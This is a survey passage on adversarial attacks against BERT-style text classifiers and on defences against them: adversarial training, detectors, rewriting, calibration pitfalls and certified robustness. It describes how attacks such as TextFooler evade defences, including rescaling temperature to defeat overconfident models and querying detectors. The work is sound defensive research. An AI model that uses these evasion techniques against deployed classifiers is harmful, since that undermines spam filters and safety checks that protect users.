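Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights θ to make the loss L small on the training examples. Adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed for images in 2014, makes the loss small on the most damaging altered version of each example:

min over θ of E [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here x is a training text, y its correct label, A(x) the set of altered texts that the attacker may use, and E the average over the training data. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is training. Each update to the weights can change which altered text gives the highest loss, so in principle the attack has to run again after every update.

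A few gradient steps approximate the inner maximum well for an image. Yoo and Qi (2021) report in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that searching through word combinations for a text can take tens of thousands of classifier runs per example. Their TextFooler attack on 1,000 IMDB reviews took 17,268 seconds, or about 17 seconds per review. At that speed, one pass through their 20,000 training reviews would take four days. The neural network that checks sentence similarity can also occupy up to 9 GB of the graphics memory needed for training.

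One shortcut is to run the attack only once, before training. Jin and colleagues tried this with TextFooler. They added altered training texts that had fooled BERT to the training data with their original labels, trained BERT again and repeated the attack. After-attack accuracy rose only from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. The added texts exploited the original classifier's weaknesses, but the repeated attack could search for new ones in the retrained classifier.

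Training on many more examples did not reliably help. Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their entire training sets, producing 103,026 altered AG News stories and 179,335 altered Yelp reviews. Retraining on these reduced TextFooler's success rate on AG News from 85.0% to 56.2%, but on Yelp the rate rose from 90.5% to 95.1%. The researchers suspect that the Yelp examples were too easy to be useful, since 26% of them changed only one or two words, compared with 11% on AG News. The procedure took about two days on each dataset, while ordinary fine-tuning took about half an hour or less.

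### A cheaper attack inside the training loop

Yoo and Qi built A2T ("Attacking to Training"), an attack fast enough to repeat during training. It resembles TextFooler but ranks words by the size of the loss gradient at each word's embedding, instead of running the model separately for every word. It also checks sentence similarity with DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that needs a tenth of the memory. With these changes, attacking 1,000 reviews took 5,988 seconds.

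A2T first trains the classifier for one pass on the original texts. Before each of the next three passes, it attacks the current classifier until it has altered versions of 20% of the training set. Training then minimises the loss on the original texts plus the loss on the altered ones. In a test on IMDB, 20% gave the most robust classifier, and attacking a larger share brought no benefit.

Ordinary accuracy barely changed. BERT's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 94.5% on IMDB and fell from 90.3% to 90.2% on SNLI. A variant that used BERT's predictions as substitutes lowered ordinary accuracy on all four datasets, by 2.4 points on SNLI. Yoo and Qi suspect that many of these substitutes changed the meaning of the text. If so, the classifier was trained on wrong labels, and the dispute over meaning affects defenses as well as attacks.

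The table gives attack success rates against BERT before and after training with A2T.

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |

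The classifier became much better at resisting A2T, the attack used to train it. Some of this resistance carried over to other attacks on the long IMDB reviews, but very little did on other datasets. A2T follows stricter similarity rules than TextFooler, so the classifier was probably trained only on milder substitutions. This is less serious than it looks, because the substitutions A2T rules out are also the most likely to change the meaning.

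Yoo and Qi also tested the retrained classifier on 1,000 stored TextFooler examples that had fooled the ordinary BERT. On IMDB, it labelled 94.0% of them correctly, but a fresh TextFooler attack succeeded on 66.0% of reviews. On MR, it labelled 57.6% of the stored examples correctly, and the fresh attack succeeded on 90.6% of reviews. Testing only on stored examples would therefore make this defence look much stronger than it is.

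### Noise in the embeddings

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, avoided the word search altogether. They added a small amount of noise δ to the embeddings X of a text and trained against the worst noise of limited size:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, X + δ, y) ]

Embeddings are continuous, so the gradient can be used to perturb them, as it is for images. The program starts with random noise, moves it a step in the direction that raises the loss, and scales it back if it exceeds ε. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass, so taking several steps makes training several times slower. But the same backward pass also gives the gradient for the classifier's weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these weight gradients over all the steps, then updates the weights once. In effect, the classifier trains on several noisy copies of each text.

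Zhu and colleagues designed FreeLB to improve accuracy on unaltered text, not security. In work on images, adversarial training had lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by as much as 10 to 15%. FreeLB raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, the set of language tests on which AdvGLUE is based, from 78.3 to 79.4, and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8.

They describe their attacker as strictly stronger than one who replaces words, because it can produce embeddings that match no text. It can move an embedding in more directions, but not as far. In the earlier example with two coordinates, "great" lies 0.14 from "superb" and 0.72 from "fine". If ε is 0.1, training covers the points within 0.1 of "great" and reaches neither word. The classifier can give the same label throughout that region and still change it when someone replaces "great" with "fine".

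The gains against real attacks were correspondingly small. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tested FreeLB on MR with DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. After a TextFooler attack, accuracy was 19.5% with FreeLB and 17.8% without it. After DeepWordBug's letter edits, it was 24.5% with FreeLB and 20.1% without it. They also tested a method that restricts the noise to blends of a word's synonyms, so that the region does contain real alternatives, but its accuracy after TextFooler was 15.1%, lower than with ordinary training.

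### Random synonyms in place of a search

Hauser and colleagues replaced the attack with random changes. For every batch of training texts, their program uses the gradient to find the 40% of words that matter most. It skips any stop words among them and replaces each of the others with a random neighbour from the tuned embeddings that TextFooler uses. It chooses less similar neighbours more often, because attacks do too. The classifier then trains on the original and altered batches together.

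Training on random changes took far less time than running an attack during training. On AG News, it took five and a half hours and reduced TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Repeating a real attack throughout training took 160 hours and reduced the success rate to 34.5%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.8%. On Yelp, training on random changes reduced the success rate further than training on the real attack did (to 29.8% against 59.5%), although Hauser and colleagues had to stop the slower training early.

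The second part of their defence runs when the classifier is in use. The program makes eight copies of each incoming text and replaces a random 40% of the words in each copy with neighbours. It then adds up the classifier's scores for the copies and chooses the label with the highest total. With both parts in place, TextFooler's success rate was 3.9% on AG News and 4.4% on Yelp, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than one point on both. Without the special training, using the random copies lowered ordinary accuracy on AG News by nearly seven points.

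The success rates of PWWS and BERT-Attack also ended up below 5%, but Hauser and colleagues had restricted both attacks to neighbours in the tuned embeddings, which cut their success rates on AG News to 16.4% and 20.7% even before any defence. A more serious limitation is that they ran every attack against the classifier without the random copies, then checked how many of the resulting texts still worked once the copies were added. A real attacker would submit texts to the whole system and react to its answers. Hauser and colleagues expected such an attack to remain difficult, but they didn't run one.

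### Detecting an attack from rare words or a vote

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and looks for signs of an attack in the text, such as rare words. In the AG News training data, the typical word that TextFooler removed appeared 736 times and the typical replacement only 18 times. The method in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore replaces rare words with their most common near-synonyms. If the classifier's answer changes a lot, the text is suspect. In one film review altered by PWWS, the method changed "impertinent" to "smart" and "odoriferous" to "sweet", and RoBERTa was then 99.9% confident that the review was positive.

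A second sign is that an altered text is fragile. The attacker has looked for a particular combination of words that fools the classifier, and random changes tend to break that combination. In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) tested this on a convolutional classifier by hiding 40% of the words in AG News stories. The classifier still labelled more than 90% of the ordinary stories correctly, and it returned to the correct label on about half of those TextFooler had altered.

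Replacing words with random synonyms worked better than hiding them because it preserves more of the meaning. The resulting detector is close to the second part of Hauser and colleagues' defence. The detector makes 25 copies of a text, replaces 60% of the words in each (80% for the long IMDB reviews) and adds up the classifier's scores for each label. If the label with the highest total differs from the classifier's original answer, the detector flags the text and uses the new label.

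The copies can be very odd. In one copy of a story about a web browser flaw, the flaw "blue users at risk". But the mistakes differ from copy to copy, and the vote returned the correct label, science and technology, with 93.6% confidence.

On IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler, BERT's accuracy was 9.5% without a detector, 83.0% with rare-word replacement and 89.1% with the vote. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews was about 92% in all three cases. Because these attacks again targeted only the classifier, Wang and colleagues ran a second test on the convolutional classifier, in which the attacker could query the classifier and detector together. That test's figures are for PWWS on AG News.

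| Defence | Accuracy when the attack ignores the detector | Accuracy when the attack includes the detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | – |
| Rare-word replacement | 75.8% | 45.4% |
| Random synonyms and a vote | 85.1% | 81.4% |

Rare-word replacement lost most of its benefit, probably because the attacker could simply choose common words. The vote kept much more of its benefit. Wang and colleagues suspect that its randomness makes it hard for an attacker to tell which substitutions help. An attacker might get around this by submitting each text several times and averaging the answers, but this would take many more queries.

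### RTD-Guard and the cost of false alarms

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model already trained to detect replaced words. ELECTRA's pretraining involves two networks. One fills hidden positions in a text with plausible tokens, and the other classifies each token as original or replaced. A synonym attack also replaces tokens with plausible alternatives, so the second network can look for these replacements without further training.

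RTD-Guard works in four steps:

1. ELECTRA gives every token in the incoming text a probability of being a replacement.
2. The program masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. It runs the classifier on the original text and on the masked one.
4. It flags the text if the probability of the original label has changed by more than about 0.3.

In one news story, an attack changed a police force's "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter". The classifier's label changed from science and technology (97% confidence) to world news (54%). After RTD-Guard masked the suspicious tokens, the classifier again chose science and technology (96%).

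Masking the least natural words causes fewer false alarms than masking the most important ones. In an ordinary review, the most important words carry the opinion, such as "great" or "awful", and masking several of them changes the classifier's answer, which triggers a false alarm. The words that ELECTRA scores as least natural in an ordinary text are mostly names and rare terms, and masking them usually leaves the classifier's answer unchanged.

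The next table shows the share of altered AG News stories that each detector caught with its threshold set to flag 10% of the unaltered ones. The first method measures how improbable the text is according to GPT-2. The third deletes each word in turn and uses a trained model to analyze how the classifier's output changes. The last column gives the time to process 2,444 stories, which took the classifier alone 8.9 seconds.

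| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TFAdjusted | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable text | 69.5% | 66.2% | 23.0% | 31.4% | 123.1 |
| Rare-word replacement | 82.4% | 91.0% | 65.0% | 64.1% | 78.3 |
| Deleting each word | 96.5% | 94.2% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 384.1 |
| RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% | 35.3 |

RTD-Guard caught even the examples from TFAdjusted, which has the strictest filters of the four attacks. This may be because, as Chiang and Lee had found, many of TFAdjusted's changes are ungrammatical word forms. On IMDB, two other detectors did slightly better than RTD-Guard against TFAdjusted.

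A false-alarm rate of 10% is high for a real service. Suppose an email provider receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 come from an attacker. RTD-Guard would catch about 98 of the 100 but also flag 9,990 legitimate messages, so only about one flagged message in a hundred would be an attack. Allowing fewer false alarms would mean catching fewer attacks, and the table doesn't show how many fewer. The voting method avoids part of this problem because it gives a flagged text a new label instead of rejecting it, so a false alarm does harm only when the new label is wrong. On AG News, the method lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary text from 94.9% to 94.6%.

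All the attacks in the comparison targeted a BERT classifier with no detector. ELECTRA is freely available, so an attacker could use it as an extra filter and discard any substitute it flags. Zhu and colleagues did not test such an attack. They do note that the method needs an ELECTRA model trained on the language of the text.

### Rewriting the text before classification

A defender can try to restore the original text instead of flagging the suspicious one. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained T5, a Transformer that turns one text into another, to do this. They ran TextFooler on a whole training set and kept every intermediate version of each text, from the first changed word to the last. T5 learned to turn each version back into the original and to copy unaltered texts unchanged.

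On short film review sentences, the rewriter's accuracy under attack was more than four percentage points higher than that of the best earlier defence. It reduced ordinary accuracy by 0.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the earlier defence. The rewriter doesn't depend on a particular classifier, so Gupta and colleagues also placed the version trained on film reviews in front of a news classifier. It improved the news classifier's robustness by more than 10%, which suggests that it had learned something general about TextFooler's substitutions.

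Their comparison also included a defence that deletes random parts of the text and combines the resulting predictions. On MultiNLI, it had the best score under attack, but its accuracy on unaltered texts was close to random guessing. The score was 100% minus the attack success rate, so the defence's mistakes on unaltered texts did not lower it.

### Overconfidence that looks like robustness

Most black-box attacks use small changes in the classifier's probabilities to guide their search. A defence that hides these changes can defeat the attack without making the classifier any harder to fool. Raina and colleagues showed that extreme confidence in the classifier's predictions has this effect.

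They changed the confidence with a temperature T, which divides every score before the softmax:

p(label c) = e^(s_c / T) / Σ e^(s_j / T)

Here s_c is the score for label c, and the sum runs over all labels. Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, so the temperature never affects which label the classifier gives a text, though it can greatly change the probabilities.

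The review from the background section has scores of 2 for "negative" and −1 for "positive". At T = 1, the probability of "negative" is 0.95. If an edit narrows the gap between the scores from 3 to 1, the probability drops to 0.73, which the attacker can see. At T = 0.05, the gap is 60 before the edit and 20 after it. Both probabilities are so close to 1 that they round to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating point, so the attacker sees no change even though the edit has brought the classifier just as close to a mistake.

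Overconfidence can also arise by accident. Raina and colleagues found that a recent adversarial training method, which had shown promise on images, made DeBERTa almost 100% confident in nearly every answer. They traced this to a step that normalises the gradients during training. Adding that step to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, had much the same effect.

The attacker's remedy is to choose a better temperature. Using some ordinary texts with known labels, the attacker looks for the T that minimises

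Σ −log p(correct label)

An overconfident classifier does badly on this measure because each near-certain mistake adds a large penalty. A higher T spreads the probabilities out again, which reduces the penalty. The attacker runs the attack on the rescaled outputs and then submits the resulting texts to the original classifier. Texts that fool the rescaled classifier also fool the original, because rescaling never changes the predicted label.

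The results are for DeBERTa on MR, attacked by TextFooler.

| Training | Accuracy before attack | After-attack accuracy | After-attack accuracy with corrected temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 17.8% | – |
| Ordinary, confidence inflated afterwards | 89.0% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, with normalised gradients | 88.6% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| The adversarial method from image research | 87.9% | 56.5% | 18.4% |

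The second row uses the same classifier as the first, so its apparent threefold gain in robustness was false. The adversarial method in the last row appeared to gain nearly 39 percentage points but kept less than one. Very low confidence also interfered with attacks, though to a lesser extent. Correcting for it fully required searching directly for the temperature at which the attack did the most damage.

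The correction requires access to the classifier's scores, or to probabilities precise enough to recover them. An attacker who sees only "100%" can't rescale the scores and has to try examples made for another model. When Raina and colleagues tried such examples, accuracy fell, but less than with the correction. Overconfidence can therefore slow some attackers, but texts that fool the classifier still exist. Without a proof that covers every allowed change, a defence has been shown to withstand only the attacks tried against it. Raina and colleagues recommend that every evaluation include a temperature correction.

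Some smaller gains survived it. Adding texts with DeepWordBug's letter edits to the training data raised accuracy under attack by DeepWordBug from 20.1% to 37.4%, and by TextFooler from 17.8% to 22.4%. Raina and colleagues also achieved a real improvement by setting the temperature to 200 during training and returning it to normal afterwards. At such a high temperature, the label probabilities are close together, so the classifier can reduce its loss only by pushing the labels' scores much further apart, which leaves an attacker a wider gap to close.

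With this change, accuracy after a TextFooler attack rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, measured with the corrected temperature, while ordinary accuracy fell by one point to 87.6%. TextFooler still succeeded on about 69% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly.

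## Proofs that no allowed word change alters the label (2019 to 2025)

An attack can try only a few of the possible changes to a text, so its failure doesn't prove that no allowed change would alter the label. If ten words each have five allowed substitutes, there are six options for each word, counting the original, and the text has 6¹⁰ versions, about 60 million. The TextFooler attack averaged at most a few thousand queries per text. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) calculated that the median IMDB review has 10³¹ versions, even with at most eight substitutes per word.

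When the texts are short and the attacker may make only a few changes, a computer can try every version. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) tested film review sentences with up to three typos, each replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. A small convolutional classifier trained on HotFlip's adversarial examples labelled 74.9% of the sentences correctly when HotFlip attacked it. The researchers then checked every version, up to 1.4 million for a single sentence, and only 25.8% of the sentences kept the correct label in all of them. For example, HotFlip had missed that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" turned the label from negative to positive.

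Certified robustness replaces the search for adversarial examples with a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the classifier's label for a given text. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. A proof can fail even when no allowed change would alter the label, so certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy against a perfect attacker. After-attack accuracy is an upper limit, because a real attack can miss changes that would work.

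### Enclosing the substitutes in a box

Both 2019 papers adapted interval bound propagation, a method from image classification. For every number inside the network, the method computes a range that contains all the values the number could take under any allowed substitution.

The first ranges cover the word embeddings. In the earlier two-coordinate example, "great" was at (1.0, 0.2), "fine" at (0.6, −0.4) and "superb" at (1.1, 0.3). If the attacker may replace "great" with either of the others, the smallest box containing all three words runs from 0.6 to 1.1 in the first coordinate and from −0.4 to 0.3 in the second.

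Suppose that a unit in the first layer computes 2a − b from the coordinates a and b. Its highest possible value combines the largest a with the smallest b, and its lowest does the opposite:

- highest: 2 × 1.1 − (−0.4) = 2.6
- lowest: 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9

The next layer takes these ranges as its inputs, and the calculation continues through the layers until each label's score has a range. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label, no combination of substitutes can change the label. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the classifier twice, however many combinations there are.

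The weakness is that the box contains more than the three words. They give the unit values of 1.8, 1.6 and 1.9, but the box also includes points such as (1.1, −0.4), which match no word and stretch the range to between 0.9 and 2.6. In an ordinary network this excess makes the method useless. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers to have narrow ranges, by minimising

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × highest possible loss within the box

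where κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The boxes started small and grew to full size during training. The training also adjusted the embeddings so that a word and its substitutes fitted into a smaller box. Without that adjustment, certified accuracy never rose above 52.2%.

The table shows the results for a convolutional classifier on IMDB, attacked with the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues.

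| Training | After-attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered reviews added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With the box method | 75.0% | 74.2% |

In the last row the two limits are almost equal, so a better attack could have gained less than one percentage point. But accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

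Jia and colleagues also considered a much simpler defence, giving a word and all its substitutes the same embedding so that swapping them has no effect. But then the substitutes of those substitutes must share the embedding too. This put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Huang and colleagues limited the attacker to a few changes per text. A box around every word would also cover texts in which every word had changed, so they started from a tighter shape. Its corners are the texts with a single change, moved away from the original in proportion to the number of changes allowed. In the test with three typos, a classifier trained this way labelled 73.1% of the sentences correctly in every version, compared with 25.8% after adversarial training. Its accuracy on unchanged sentences was 74.2%, compared with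 79.8% after ordinary training.

### Why the boxes grow too large for BERT

These classifiers had only a few layers. The method treats the inputs to each layer as if they varied independently, and the resulting error grows with each layer. Suppose that two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0.9 and 2.6, and that a unit in the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the method computes a range of −1.7 to 1.7. If each layer merely doubled the width of the ranges, BERT's twelve layers would multiply that width by 4,096.

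Attention makes this worse, because it multiplies queries by keys and both have ranges. Jia and colleagues worked out bounds for this multiplication and for softmax, and reached a certified accuracy of 72.4% on natural language inference with a small attention model far shallower than BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the method gave no usable result on BERT, and attributes this to the bounds growing exponentially with depth.

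### A vote over random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies BERT using only its outputs. It uses randomised smoothing, which replaces the classifier's single prediction with a vote among its predictions on many randomly altered copies of the text. Hauser and colleagues' defence also takes such a vote, but *SAFER* chooses the random changes to make a proof about the vote possible.

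SAFER prepares a pool of up to 100 related words for every word in the vocabulary. It makes copies of a text by replacing each word with a random member of that word's pool. BERT labels the copies, and SAFER returns the most common label.

If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the copies draw from the synonym's pool instead. The two pools mostly contain the same words. Suppose they share 95 of their 100 words and the attacker swaps three such words. The overlap for the whole text is then 0.95³ ≈ 0.857, so each label's share of the vote can change by at most 0.143. The winner may lose that much while the runner-up gains it, so a lead of more than 0.286 guarantees the label. In general the lead must exceed

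2 × (1 − q₁q₂…q_R)

where R is the number of words the attacker may change and each q is the smallest overlap between a word's pool and the pool of any of its synonyms. Ye and colleagues let the attacker change every word in the text.

With BERT, SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. A TextFooler attack had reduced an ordinary BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. Much of SAFER's advantage over Jia and colleagues' box method came from being able to use BERT. With a convolutional network, SAFER's certified accuracy was 81.16%, against 79.74% for the box method. The box method had scored 74.2% in its own paper, which used a different list of synonyms. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, SAFER's certified accuracy was only 24.92%, against 14.00% for the box method.

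Pool size strongly affects both ordinary and certified accuracy. With the convolutional network on IMDB, pools of 20 words gave 88.47% ordinary accuracy but only 65.58% certified accuracy, because small pools overlap less. Pools of 1,000 words lowered ordinary accuracy to 67.54% because the copies no longer resembled the review. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER gained some robustness only when its ordinary accuracy fell from 96% to 82%, and attributes this to pools that connect unrelated words.

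### Hiding words instead of replacing them

SAFER and the box method both require the defender to know which substitutes the attacker will use, but no list covers BERT-Attack's substitutes or DeepWordBug's misspellings. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, removed this requirement with RanMASK, which hides random words in each copy of the text and again takes a vote. BERT and similar models suit this method well because they were pretrained to predict hidden words.

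Take a text of 50 words, and let each copy leave a random five visible. An attacker changes two words in any way they like. Now hide the same 45 positions in the original text and in the altered one. If both changed words are among the hidden ones, the two copies are identical, and the classifier must give them the same label. The chance of that is

(45 × 44) / (50 × 49) ≈ 0.81

At least one changed word is visible in the other 19% of copies. In the worst case, all of those had voted for the winning label and now vote against it, so the winner can lose at most 0.19 of the vote. With two labels it still wins if it keeps more than half. A vote share above 0.69 on the original text is therefore enough to certify the label against any change to any two words. For h words, k of them visible, and d changes, the largest possible loss is

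Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from h.

With five changed words, Δ is 0.42 and the required share rises to 0.92. With seven, Δ is above 0.5, so even a unanimous vote can't prove that the label will stay the same. Leaving more words visible also makes the proof harder. If 25 of the 50 are visible, a single changed word appears in half of the copies, and no vote share is high enough.

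RanMASK therefore has to hide most of a text, and how accurately a classifier can label what remains depends on the task. The table gives results for RoBERTa on AG News and SST-2, a set of film review sentences. "Certified words" is the number of words an attacker can change in at least half of the texts without changing a correct label.

| Words hidden | AG News accuracy | AG News certified words | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 certified words |
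|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

Many of the words in a story about football point to sport, so a few visible ones are enough to identify the topic. The sentiment of a short review may depend on one word, and hiding 90% of the words usually hides that one.

The certified figures are probably somewhat too high. Zeng and colleagues multiply Δ by a factor β, the winning label's share of the votes among copies of the original text that show at least one attacked position. They estimated β for randomly chosen positions, found it close to the label's overall vote share, and used that share instead. In the example, this lowers the threshold from 0.69 to 0.62. But an attacker doesn't choose positions at random. If "love" is the only positive word in a review, the classifier will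 label nearly every copy that shows it "positive", so β for that position is close to 1. The threshold of 0.69 assumes β = 1 and is safe whichever words the attacker picks.

A program cannot classify all 2.1 million ways of leaving five of 50 words visible, so it estimates the vote from a sample, which adds a sampling error. RanMASK used 5,000 copies per text and a confidence level of 95%. If 70% of the copies get the winning label, the true share could be as low as 0.689 at that confidence level, short of the required 0.692. At 71%, the proof succeeds. SAFER also drew 5,000 copies but accepted only a 1% risk of error, which with two labels adds about 0.05 to the lead it needs. The box method has no sampling error and doesn't need thousands of runs per text.

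### Inserted and deleted words

A single inserted word voids a certificate from SAFER or RanMASK, because both proofs compare the texts position by position. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) solved this by deleting random words instead of masking them. If the program deletes the word an attacker inserted, the remaining text could also have come from the original.

Suppose the program deletes each word with probability 0.9. It then deletes all r changed words with probability 0.9ʳ, and the label cannot change if its lead exceeds 2 × (1 − 0.9ʳ). A lead of 0.90 protects the label against five edits, in any mix of insertions, deletions and replacements.

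The next table shows CERT-ED's results with RoBERTa. The last column is the median number of certified edits.

| Task | Average length in words | Ordinary RoBERTa | Accuracy with CERT-ED | Certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam detection | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Satirical news detection | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

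Adding the guarantee barely reduces the spam filter's accuracy. But six edits are few for a spammer, who may add 30 words or more, as in Lowd and Meek's tests. CERT-ED also helped in practice beyond the certified range. Under a TextFooler attack, the spam filter's accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 36.2% for ordinary RoBERTa.

### Certificates for large language models

Since randomised smoothing needs only a model's answers, it also works on large language models that developers offer solely as an online service. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, applied it to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, using it to classify texts and solve arithmetic word problems. Such a model isn't fine-tuned to read texts full of gaps, so CluCERT tries to make the copies more natural:

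1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and the program keeps a fixed number of the most important ones.
2. The program hides random words in this shortened text and fills the gaps with synonyms from WordNet and from embeddings.
3. It groups the resulting copies by meaning and discards all but the largest group.
4. The language model answers each remaining copy, and the program computes a certificate from the vote with a bound like RanMASK's.

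On average, CluCERT certified 3.51 changed words on AG News, 1.58 on SST-2 and 1.16 on the arithmetic problems. RanMASK's averages with the same model were 2.78, 1.24 and 0.80. SelfDenoise, an earlier method that uses a language model to fill the gaps, came between them on all three. CluCERT took about a seventh of SelfDenoise's time, because looking up a synonym is much faster than generating one with a large model.

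These certificates are weaker than they appear from the numbers. They count changes to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text, and those edits could also affect which words the first step keeps. The proof also assumes that two copies are identical whenever all the changed words are hidden. That holds if the filler depends only on the visible words, but a synonym from WordNet depends on the hidden word. If the attacker has replaced "thoughtful" with "polite", the program may fill the same gap with different words.

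### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate from SAFER or the box method covers every substitute on its list but no other changes, so a misspelling or an unlisted synonym can still change the label. The list can also contain bad synonyms, and Chiang and Lee had found many of them in the tuned embeddings. If a listed substitute changes the correct label, the classifier can be certified only if it mislabels either the original text or the changed one.

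RanMASK and CERT-ED don't need a list of allowed substitutions because they allow any change, but this means their certificates can also cover changes that alter the correct label. If a film review has a certificate for any two word changes, the classifier's label stays the same even if someone replaces "good" with "bad" or inserts "not". This matters less for spam or news topics, where changing two words rarely changes the correct label.

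A certificate guarantees that no allowed word change alters the label, but the label can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that calls every review positive would be certified on every text. Certified accuracy counts only the certified labels that are also correct, so it can be measured only on test data with known answers. Every proof also needs a complete description of the changes it covers, which nobody has for a chat model whose users can type anything.

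## From wrong labels to harmful outputs: how the security question changed (2018 to 2026)

Most attacks, defences and proofs for text classifiers assume an attacker who receives a text, changes a few words and must keep its meaning. Well before anyone had to defend a chat model, researchers doubted that many real attackers worked this way. Chat models made the assumption hard to keep, because their attackers usually have no original text to preserve and no label to flip.

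### Doubts about invisible changes

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) looked at more than fifty papers on defences, mainly about images, and argued that they mostly studied "toy games" with no link to a real security problem. One of the five researchers was Ian Goodfellow, who had helped start this line of work in 2014. He and his co-authors had chosen tiny changes to pixels as a toy problem because it was easy to score, and had hoped a solution would carry over to harder problems.

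By 2018 that hope looked weak. Nobody had broken the best defence for handwritten digits as long as each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by no more than 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues ignored that limit and altered only the background, which left the digits easy to read, and the defended network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six queries. The blog post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* suggests that small changes stayed popular partly because one short equation defines them and researchers can study them without knowing about any application.

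Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they may submit:

- Indistinguishable change: the attacker receives an example and may change it only in ways that nobody can notice.
- Content-preserving change: the attacker receives an example and may change it visibly, as long as the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture, since the viewers only want to see the fight.
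- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that looks genuine to people, such as a disguise that does not alert a guard.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that delivers a payload, such as an advertisement or working malware.
- Unconstrained input: anything goes, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) gives plausible cases for every kind of attack except the indistinguishable change, which is the closest to what most of the defence papers studied. TextFooler and similar attacks come closest to the content-preserving kind, because a reader can see the new words but the text is supposed to mean the same. Spam is content-constrained, because it has to advertise something, but the spammer can write a different advertisement if a filter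 blocks the first.

An attacker may also have an easier option than crafting an adversarial example. Someone who wants to make a self-driving car crash can knock over a stop sign instead of adding the subtle markings that many papers gave as an example. The simplest option is the test set attack, Gilmer and colleagues' term for changing nothing and hoping for a mistake. The BERT classifier in the TextFooler experiments mislabelled 14% of unaltered film review sentences, so an attacker free to choose the sentence would need about seven tries on average to find an error. A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs makes this attack easier.

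Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point, and the paper includes his view. He thought that the number of errors mattered less than whether an attacker could find them easily and repeat them. How much ordinary accuracy to give up then depends on how often attackers turn up. If they send a share p of all inputs, a defence breaks even when

(1 − p) × ordinary accuracy lost = p × after-attack accuracy gained

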